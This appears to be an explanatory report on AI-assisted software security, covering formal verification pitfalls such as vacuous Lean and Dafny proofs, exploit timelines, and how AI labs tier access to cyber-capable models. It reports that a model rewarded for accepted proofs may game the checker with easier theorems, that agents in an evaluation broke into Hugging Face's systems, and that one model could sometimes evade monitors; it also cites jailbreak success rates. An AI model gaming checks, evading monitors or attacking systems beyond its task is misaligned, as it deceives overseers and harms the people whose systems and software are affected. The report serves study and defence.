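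Some ML-KEM programs had a timing flaw called KyberSlash. They divided secret numbers, and on some processors how long a division takes depends on the numbers. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024), in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, say an attacker could have used the flaw to recover the private key. Their verification work helped uncover it in other people's programs, because their method forbids operations such as dividing secret numbers or branching on them.

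That rule applies to the Rust source. A compiler may turn source code without branches into machine code that has them, and Bhargavan says Cryspen proves nothing about timing in the compiled program. Amazon Web Services (2026) avoids this gap by proving that the machine code of its ML-KEM and ML-DSA routines gives correct results, is memory-safe and runs in constant time. These proofs still assume which instructions always take the same time, and they don't cover attacks that use hidden effects inside the processor.

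### Changes after the proof

ML-DSA's signature verification should reject any signature that contains too large a number. In one version of the scheme, the limit is 130,994. In January 2025, a programmer reorganising the code of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library, doubled part of the formula for the limit, which raised it to 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so this check could no longer reject anything, and libcrux would have accepted some signatures that every correct program rejects. Cryspen had proved many of the arithmetic routines that the verification function uses but not the function itself, so no proof failed when the limit changed. Cryspen corrected the error 14 months later.

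Changes to proved code are safer if the build reruns the proofs. Bhargavan says every change to libcrux must pass verification again before the team accepts it. But Symbolic Software found no automatic run that included the slow proofs, so a change could have broken them without anyone noticing. Rerunning the proofs also doesn't reveal a weak specification. If an IronFleet programmer had accidentally deleted the protection against repeated requests, every proof would still have passed.

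### Theorems that guarantee nothing

A proof is vacuous if its theorem holds for reasons that have nothing to do with the program. Here is a vacuous theorem in Lean about the faulty parser with the 64-byte buffer, where *n* is the length that the message declares:

```lean
theorem parser_is_safe (n : Nat)
    (h1 : n > 64) (h2 : n < 10) :
    WritesStayInBuffer n := by
  exfalso   -- look for a contradiction
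  omega     -- no n is above 64 and below 10
```

Lean accepts a valid proof that the parser is safe for any length that is both above 64 and below 10. No such length exists, so the theorem is true of the patched parser, the unpatched one and any other program. A theorem can also be uninformative because its conclusion is too weak, for example that the parser either writes out of bounds or doesn't.

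A proof checker can't detect this because it only checks that the proof leads to the theorem. *ProofStudio* (2026) calls that check verification and distinguishes it from validation, which means checking whether the theorem matches what people wanted. If a model gets a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof, the easiest way to get it may be to write an easier theorem.

Contradictory assumptions are rarely as obvious as in the parser example. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a formal version of a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions from optics. The formal version passed an automatic check that translated it back into ordinary language and compared it with the original. A later review of the proof found that two of the assumptions could not both be true.

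*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI-written proofs establish about simple programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. An `ensures` clause states what must be true when a function finishes, such as that its result is the largest number in a list. Without one, the verifier still checks that the function terminates and doesn't use invalid list positions, but not that its result is correct.

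The team reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it three sets of programming exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise. They also checked whether at least one clause referred to a definition in a separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
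| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a clause that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no proof that they gave the right answer. Most were probably right anyway, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed ordinary tests. The example in the system's instructions had no `ensures` clause, and the model seems to have copied its form. The result therefore reflects those instructions more than what Claude could have proved.

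Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the last row of the table exaggerates the problem. Their check rejects a useful clause such as "the result is twice the input" if the clause doesn't refer to the separate file. It also accepts a definition that is always true, as long as the clause mentions it.

They also tested VCG, a system that their company, Emergence AI, built to enforce this check. In one set of exercises, it produced 1,080 fully verified Rust programs, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed tests withheld from the system. In another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. A faulty specification is the most obvious explanation, but mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also have caused some failures.

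In the second set, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed a check that the specification accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones, along with related checks. As with ML-KEM in libcrux, the fault was often in the specification and not in the program.

### Checking the specification

Some of this checking is easy to automate. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a test for contradictory assumptions that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. In the parser example, Lean would accept the proof with any conclusion in place of `WritesStayInBuffer n`, so the test would flag it. The method can miss other kinds of empty theorems, and its developers set it to reject some good theorems rather than let bad ones through.

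People can also plant a bug and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and reruns the verification. It rediscovered IronFleet's gap on repeated requests, although it needed 18 attempts on average for one function and about 8,000 for another. People could use an AI model to pick more promising changes based on what the program does.

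Running the specification on known examples catches other errors. A single test that scaled up the number zero would have exposed the mistake in libcrux's ML-KEM specification. Ordinary testing works well for the unproved code around a proof. Fonseca and colleagues' automatic tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

The hardest mistakes to catch are those that the program and its specification share. A bug can remain in proved code only if the specification allows it. If a programmer and a specification writer work independently and each get a rule wrong one time in 100, they will both make the same mistake at most one time in 10,000. But if one model writes both the program and the specification from the same misreading of the request, the proof gives almost no protection. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write the specification write its tests.

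*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work of establishing that they can be trusted. Somebody still has to read the 26,000 lines that DeepMind's proofs about Signal depend on, and that takes expert time.

### The objection of 1979

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs about programs would never matter as much as proofs do in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it in their own work. *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (Koenig, 2014) quotes the 1979 paper's remark that very few theorems are ever "understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians". A program's proof is long and dull, so it is even less likely to find such readers. The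 1979 paper added that programs keep changing and that many real programs are too complicated to specify.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied at the time in his *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on the letter, he said the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions, partly because it treated the most naive supporters of verification as typical.

The objection about readers is now much weaker, because Rocq checks Claude's 180 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. People do have to trust Rocq, but many unrelated projects use it, so a serious error in it has a good chance of being found. The objection about change is also weaker, since models can redo a proof much more cheaply than an expert can. But if the requirements change, people have to revise the specification first.

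The complexity of specifications is still a problem. An earlier version of the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis begins with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches a vague intuition of it. No proof checker can show this. The errors in libcrux's specifications remained for about 18 months until an outsider compared the specifications with the published standard. That comparison is the kind of social process De Millo and colleagues had in mind, applied to the specification instead of the proof.

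### Which software can people specify?

Memory safety largely avoids this difficulty because its definition is short and almost the same for an image decoder as for a browser, so nobody has to know what the program is for. Every project can use the same definition, so many people have a reason to examine it, and someone would probably find an error. The definition needs some adjustment for unusual programs, such as a JavaScript engine that writes its own machine code or a driver that controls a device through particular memory addresses.

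Correct behavior for a browser has no agreed definition. A browser has to interpret badly written pages, warn about deceptive sites and support features that change every few weeks. People can state some rules, for instance that one website can't read another's stored passwords, but no list of such rules describes the whole program. The table roughly ranks software from easiest to hardest to specify.

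| Software | What to prove it against | What is hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms | A published mathematical definition | Leaks through timing and hardware |
| Compression and file decoders | A published format | What to do with damaged files |
| Compilers | Formal definitions of the language and processor | Cases that the language leaves undefined |
| Small kernels | Rules on who may read or change what | Timing and the behaviour of devices |
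| Distributed databases | All copies behave like one | Failures, repeated requests, administration |
| Business and web applications | Each organisation's own rules on access and payments | Most of the intended behaviour |
| Browsers and office programs | Separate security rules | Nearly everything the user sees |

Even in the upper half, a specification based on a published description can be wrong. Cryspen made its mistakes while copying an exact standard. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* says that formal specifications for distributed databases are rarely complete. Antithesis sells testing, but the bugs in the four unverified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied are consistent with its claim. Of 555 reported bugs, only 12 were in the protocols, which have short and well-studied specifications. There were 160 in management tools, where users mostly want whatever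 is convenient, and 230 in the code that stores data on each machine. Storage is a much better target for proof than management tools, because people can at least agree that the system should return the data they saved.

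## Which approach protects soonest, and which gives attackers the least?

Bug hunting usually protects users soonest, because a developer can fix a flaw in the version people already run. It also helps attackers most, since reports and patches reveal flaws that are still in many users' software. Memory-safe code and proofs take longer to reach users, but they reveal much less to attackers and can do more to keep the number of flaws low.

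### A simple model of the flaws that remain

Suppose that each week a program gains *a* new vulnerabilities and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the remaining ones. The number remaining, *S*, then changes by *a* − *dS* a week. It stops changing when *dS* equals *a*, so it settles at *a*/*d*.

The numbers are only illustrative. With *a* = 2 new vulnerabilities a week and *d* = 0.02, the stock settles at 2/0.02 = 100, which is the table's starting point. AI bug hunting raises *d*, while writing new code in a memory-safe language lowers *a*.

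| Change | After 13 weeks | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Double *d* | 80 | 56 | 50 |
| Cut *a* by 80% | 82 | 48 | 20 |
| Both | 64 | 21 | 10 |

Doubling *d* is slightly better for the first 25 weeks, and cutting *a* is better after that. The two also work well together, because *d* determines how quickly the old flaws disappear. Their number decays exponentially, as in the old Android code, so half of the initial flaws are gone after 35 weeks if *d* is 0.02, and after 17 weeks if it is 0.04.

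The number of flaws in a real program may change much more slowly. A *d* of 0.02 means the average flaw lasts 50 weeks, whereas the earlier examples assumed four years. With four-year lifetimes, doubling *d* would leave fewer flaws than the 80% cut in new flaws for about two years. An 80% cut is also optimistic unless we count only memory errors. If a safe language prevented 17% of all new flaws, the share Stenberg estimated for curl, the stock would settle at 83.

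Replacing old code reduces the stock of flaws as soon as users install the new version. If 30 of a program's 100 flaws are in its parser, a new parser with no flaws cuts the stock to 70. The stock stays at 70 if the old parser also accounted for 30% of new flaws and the new one adds none, but it climbs back to 89 within a year if programmers keep adding flaws at the old rate. A real replacement also brings some flaws of its own, as Ubuntu's Rust tools did.

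A proof about existing code removes no flaws if the code needed no changes, as with the proofs that Anthropic is publishing. It shows that the code had no flaws of a certain kind, so defenders can search elsewhere. If the developers rerun the proof after every change, it also keeps out new flaws of that kind. When a flaw blocks the proof, somebody has to fix it and users have to install the fix, just as in bug hunting.

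Only installed fixes count towards *d*. Suppose maintainers can get only two fixes a week to users. If two new flaws appear each week, the stock stays at 100 even if AI models find ten times as many bugs. If new flaws fall to 0.4 a week, the stock drops to 17 within a year. The backlog of unfixed reports suggests that many open-source projects are limited by how fast they can deliver fixes, so preventing new flaws would help them more than finding old ones faster. Likewise, a Rust library protects users only once it is adopted.

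AI has shortened the time it takes to produce a proof or rewrite. Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days and wrote proofs for 239 test programs in a few weeks. When the owner controls the library, as Google does with its image decoder, the change can then reach users almost as quickly as a patch. For most other software, people first have to decide whether to trust the new version.

### What attackers learn from each result

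An attacker who obtains a vulnerability report doesn't have to search for the flaw, and the report often includes an input that triggers it. Finders therefore keep reports secret until a patch is ready, but secrecy now protects less than it did. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security expert Schneier quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. Another programmer, Simon Willison, comments that finding flaws this quickly seems incompatible with embargoes, in which a few open-source developers prepare a fix before anyone else hears of the flaw.

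A published patch has a similar effect. Anyone who reads the length check added to the parser with the 64-byte buffer can see what was wrong with the old version. People who have not updated are then in more danger, because attackers no longer need to search the whole program.

A finished proof gives attackers little useful information. If someone has proved that the parser never writes outside its buffer, an attacker learns not to look for an overflow there. An attacker might use the proof's assumptions to decide where to look next, such as in code the theorem doesn't cover, but could usually learn that from the program itself.

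Rewriting a library in a memory-safe language also reveals little about specific flaws, although the accompanying tests can expose them. Google's comparison found an out-of-bounds write in a C image decoder that other people were still using, so publishing that result would have helped attackers as much as any bug report.

Failed proofs are more dangerous, because a record of where the proof fails for the unpatched parser is nearly as useful to an attacker as a report of the overflow. Most failures are less informative, since the prover may just have missed a step. So if Anthropic publishes a specification for a program but no proof, that program may be a slightly more attractive target, but an attacker would still have to find out whether it has a flaw.

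### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

By some measures, attackers now exploit flaws, on average, before a patch exists. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

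The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after each is patched and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days. A few long spying campaigns could have this effect, and Mandiant investigates many of those.

VulnCheck's data cover a wider range of attacks. Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025 (*State of Exploitation 2026*) and another 495 for the first half of 2026 (*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The security firm Rapid7 (2026) counted serious flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure.

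| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) | Help Net Security, Kutscher |
| Exploited by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| New serious flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 (2024) | 146 (2025) | Rapid7 |

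For the 23% of flaws, faster patching after publication would have come too late to prevent the first attacks. Defenders would have had to find these flaws earlier or avoid introducing them. Users who updated promptly may have escaped attacks on the other 77%, about 380 flaws. The 380 figure is probably too high, since evidence of an attack often surfaces long after it happens. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

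AI has made it much cheaper to turn a known flaw into an attack. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. These exploits give someone with limited access to a machine full control of it.

Attackers have begun to automate this work too. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) summarises Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's analysts found a criminal system that studied patches for popular web applications, wrote exploits and ran them without human help. The system's server also held data from victims. Two months earlier, the analysts had not seen any fully autonomous attacks of this kind.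 They think attackers may get more from patched flaws than from searching for unknown ones, because a patch greatly narrows the search.

Riley also describes two flaws in print-management software. Within a day of their disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models began attacking hundreds of organisations. A company that tests each update for a week before installing it would still have been unprotected when the attacks began.

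The total number of attacks had not risen nearly as much by mid-2026. Garrity found that exploited flaws grew by 10% over the previous six months, while published flaws grew by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. But these data end in June, before Google found the automated system and before the release of several stronger models.

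Defenders can sometimes block attacks on a flaw before they patch it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, an open-source tool that adds AI-generated shields to a running Linux system without interrupting it. This could help companies that need time to test a patch. But the flaw is still there, and an attacker could presumably study a published shield to learn what it blocks.

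### Is proof a purely defensive skill?

A finished proof is mostly useful to defenders, but the model that wrote it may also be good at attacks. The more closely the two skills are linked, the harder it is for laboratories to improve a model's proof writing without also improving its ability to attack.

AI models' coding and attack skills have grown at similar speeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks by the time human experts need to complete them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For ordinary software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research non-profit. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in the spring, exceeded the cyber trend.

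This is fairly weak evidence of a link, because models were improving at almost everything. AISI also had only six cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two from several hundred attempts. They explain that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at patching.

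But exploit writing can lag behind other skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks. It matches Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, on many coding and reasoning tests, and is sometimes ahead. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, it also finds vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate. But it is far behind Mythos 5 at turning them into exploits.

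Anthropic attributes this gap to its decision not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That is plausible, since the model does well on other hard tasks, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview became good at exploits without that training, and Opus 5 is still better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Leaving out offensive training seems to slow the growth of exploit skill but not prevent it.

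The gap between finding flaws and writing exploits helps defenders, who need to find flaws but seldom need a complete exploit. But an attacker could find a flaw with one model and write the exploit with another, or by hand.

Anthropic tried a more active approach with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. The effort evidently didn't prevent progress in coding, but the coding score doesn't measure how much attack skill the effort removed.

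Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge of attacks from models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) presents a method that greatly lowered a model's score on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on its answers about general computing. These were question-and-answer tests, and a model that can no longer name a technique might still rediscover it by reading code and experimenting.

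*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is pessimistic about removing a skill from a trained model and recommends filtering the training data instead. Filtering should work best when dangerous knowledge comes from identifiable texts, such as instructions for making a weapon. If exploit skill comes largely from general coding ability, there may be no such texts to remove. Filtering out everything about memory errors would also make the model worse at fixing them.

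There seems to be no published test of whether training a model only on proofs makes it better at exploits. The skills likely overlap, since both tasks require working out exactly what a program's memory contains at each step. A model that can show why a parser's length check is sufficient can probably also work out what happens when the check is missing. But an exploit also has to defeat the operating system's defences, such as randomised memory addresses, and proving a program safe doesn't involve that. Training a model to write proofs is therefore better than training it to write exploits, but proof probably isn't a purely defensive skill. Laboratories can control what a model's users receive more reliably than they can separate its defensive skills from its offensive ones.

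### Do defenders gain in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as defenders use models to fix bugs before new code ships. They compare it with fuzzing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers think attackers could have the advantage in the short run if laboratories release such models carelessly, and that the transition may be tumultuous even if laboratories are careful.

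Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* gives a further reason for optimism. Once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it again, and defenders can share what they find. But attackers can also reuse their work, because one flaw in a common library may work against thousands of targets. The essay leaves several questions open, including whether AI will become as good at fixing flaws as it is at finding them, and how quickly customers will install the fixes.

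Galois, which works in formal verification, expects defenders to lose a race to find bugs. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders have to find every bug because attackers need only one good one, and recommends proving the most critical parts of software correct.

An attacker's chance of finding a flaw depends heavily on how many remain. Suppose the attacker has a 2% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is then 87% with 100 flaws (1 − 0.98^100), 64% with 50, and 18% with ten. In the earlier model, doubling *d* left 50 flaws, and reaching ten also required an 80% cut in new flaws. That supports Galois' view that faster patching alone isn't enough.

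However, attackers often need more than one flaw. Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities, because a browser has several layers of defence. If an attack needs one flaw from each of four components, and each has 100, the attacker succeeds 57% of the time. Halving the number of flaws in each component cuts this to 16%. The calculation also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. If defenders use the same models as attackers and search first, they will tend to remove the flaws that attackers would have found most easily.

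Defenders may not have long to search for bugs before attackers can search with similar models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are catching up with the best closed ones. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both completed reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

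With *d* = 0.02, defenders would remove 29% to 45% of today's flaws in four to seven months. Doubling *d* would raise this to 50% to 70%, but if the average flaw lasts four years, they would remove only 8% to 14%. Even if defenders have the better models, many of the flaws those models could find will remain when attackers get similar ones. Defenders may have longer than seven months, since AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

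Cryptocurrency may show the effects of the transition early, since its code is often public and a successful attacker can take money at once. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites counts of 16 hacks in January 2026, about 40 a month from April to June, and 50 in August. August's losses were half of July's, so attackers seem to be hitting a larger number of smaller targets. zkSecurity argues that AI has made it worthwhile to attack projects that were once too small to bother with. But the company sells security audits, and the counts alone don't show that AI caused the rise.

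It also predicts that confirming and handling serious bugs will become the main bottleneck for defenders. It recommends combining testing, AI bug hunting, human audits and proof, with the strongest guarantees for the most critical properties.

Even flawless software would prevent only some attacks. Kutscher reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Others telephoned staff and persuaded them to give access, or used access that an earlier intruder had gained. Most successful intrusions that year still came from ordinary human and organisational failures rather than from AI.

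### Equipment that nobody updates

Many routers, cameras and industrial machines get no updates, either because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or because they were never able to install any. In the simple model, both *a* and *d* are zero for these devices. Their number of flaws stays the same, but attackers learn about more of them, because each patch for a newer version may reveal a flaw in the old one. Bug hunting can therefore make these devices less safe while making nearly everything else safer.

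Attackers already favour the routers and similar devices that connect an organisation to the internet. Kutscher explains that these devices store few records and usually can't run ordinary security software. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and investigators then can't tell how the intruder got in.

Like patches, proofs and rewrites don't help a device that can't install new software, but they don't expose it the way a patch does. The owner can replace the device, disconnect it from the internet or put another machine in front of it to block attacks. CISA has issued a directive to US government agencies about such unsupported network devices.

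The choice of method matters more for products that manufacturers haven't sold yet. If a camera will go ten years without an update, finding a flaw after the sale achieves little, so the manufacturer has to remove flaws beforehand. AI bug hunting can help, but models will improve over those ten years and probably find flaws that today's models miss. A proof that the camera's network code has no memory errors would still hold against those later models, as long as its assumptions are right.

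## How should AI laboratories divide and release these capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI let almost anyone use their models to review and patch code, but reserve exploit writing for vetted customers. Both have promised large sums to defenders, mostly as free use of their models. Their published commitments are mainly about finding and fixing flaws, and none sets aside a stated amount for rewriting or proof.

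### Anthropic's move from partners to tiers

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

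The next step was to give people the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a finished patch has much less chance to steer the model towards an attack than someone who can instruct it directly. Claude Security, the company's scanning product, therefore runs on Mythos 5 but returns only a list of findings with suggested fixes. A person has to approve each patch.

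In October, Anthropic gave a wider group direct access to its strongest models, in three tiers. The table summarises the tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, exploit writing | Organisations | 75 |
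| Specialized | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

An open-source maintainer with a paid plan and a passport can apply for the Defense tier and should hear back in about two days. People who don't apply can still use the public models to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and deliberate mass destruction of data in every tier.

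Some defenders will still not get access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an applicant, including doubts about their identity and a risk that someone could force them to hand over their access. That is reasonable, but it means a maintainer may be refused because of where they live, even though people everywhere use their library.

### OpenAI's tiers and the Critical rating

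OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved people the general-purpose model without the automatic filters that screen everyone else's requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. The newest, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, came out in November and was trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often the earlier models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining vulnerabilities into one attack.

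| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters hardly changed Sol's result, so Sol must have learned almost all of these refusals in training. Further training then raised the figure from 2% to 95%. OpenAI can evidently make two versions of a model that differ greatly in how readily they help with attacks, and give them to different people.

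The difference in skill is much smaller. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Sol with Daybreak Blue refuses 98% of one set of attack requests, but it wrote exploits readily here, presumably because the benchmark task didn't look like an attack on anyone. An attacker can also try to make a request look harmless.

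OpenAI decides how carefully to release a model partly by rating its cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model gets the highest rating, "Critical", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for those flaws without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In September GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive this rating.

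A model rated Critical can still be released, but it needs safeguards against people who want to use it for attacks and against the model attacking something on its own. These have to be in place during development as well as before release. Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations had already carried out the second kind of attack, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and held back certain larger runs for longer. When it released Astra, it initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

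In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks on Astra, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI uses separate filters and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers ask it to, so none of these layers is fully reliable.

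### What the published money is for

OpenAI advertises the largest offer, $1 billion in credits for defenders, on its *Daybreak* page. Anthropic has promised less in total but has published more about how it divides the money. Willison (2026) quotes the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python language, on a separate two-year grant. For comparison, the table includes ARIA, a British government research funder, which describes its offer in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

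| Commitment | Amount | Form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak | $1 billion | Credits | Defenders in general |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits | Scanning and securing critical software |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Patching, automation, protection against whole classes of attack |
| Anthropic, open-source organisations | $4 million | Cash | Helping maintainers respond |
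| Anthropic, Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Cash | Python's security and upkeep |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £20 million | Research funding | AI-assisted proof of critical software |

Only ARIA's money is specifically for proof. The third aim of Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund could cover both proof and rewriting, but Anthropic hasn't said how much it will spend on each aim. Going by Theorem's estimate for OpenSSL, the whole fund would pay for no-crash proofs of about 160 libraries of that size, or 16 if the estimate is ten times too low.

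Google and Microsoft are Glasswing partners and also run their own projects. Google has used its models for bug hunting (CodeMender's patches), memory-safe rewriting (the Rust version of giflib) and proof (the proofs about Signal). Microsoft's recent results are mostly from bug hunting in its own products and in Rust's standard library. A dollar comparison with these companies would mean little because much of their spending goes on software they own.

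Anthropic's credits are worth about 25 times as much as its cash gifts. Credits pay for model time, which is useful for scans and proofs, but maintainers can't use them to pay rent or hire a colleague. In November, 4,458 of Anthropic's reports to maintainers had no known patch. At the Great Refactor proposal's $3,000 per repair, fixing them all would cost $13.4 million, which is more than twice Anthropic's cash gifts but only a tenth of its credits.

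### How far to shift towards proof

Galois, which sells verification, wants proof to replace the cycle of finding and patching bugs, at least in critical software. Its description of a finished proof as "the last patch you need" goes too far, since specifications can be wrong and unproved code around the proved code can fail. Its plan is more modest. Galois would build benchmarks for AI-written proofs, then better tools, and then prove components, starting with those where a guarantee is most valuable, such as those that isolate memory or control access.

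Galois is alarmed that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. But Mozilla could have been clearing a backlog that had built up over many years. One month of data is not enough to tell. If it was a backlog, the number of fixes should fall as findable flaws become scarcer. If each new model instead finds hundreds more, Galois has the better explanation.

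ARIA is as ambitious about proof but more tentative. It wants to know whether AI-assisted proof could support an effort on the scale of the Y2K campaign, in which organisations worldwide corrected date errors before 2000. It is funding fast-moving teams to try it with whatever models and tools they can get.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes the most detailed case against a large shift. It assumes that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size, so if a program of *L* lines took *P* person-years to prove, one of *n* lines would take *P*(*n*/*L*)². The reference is seL4, with 10,000 lines and an optimistic estimate of eight person-years. For Linux's 40 million lines, the formula gives 128 million person-years.

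Recent results have weakened the cost argument. By the same formula, using the 20 person-years that seL4 actually took, OpenSSL's half a million lines would take 50,000 person-years. Even if AI made the work 100 times faster, it would take 500 person-years, or $100 million at $200,000 a year. Theorem's estimate is about 450 times lower. Theorem presumably has a much weaker guarantee in mind than seL4's, which explains part of the gap. But the essay also predicted that AI would speed up the work only three to ten times over the next few years, and models have since written proofs in weeks that would have taken people many years.

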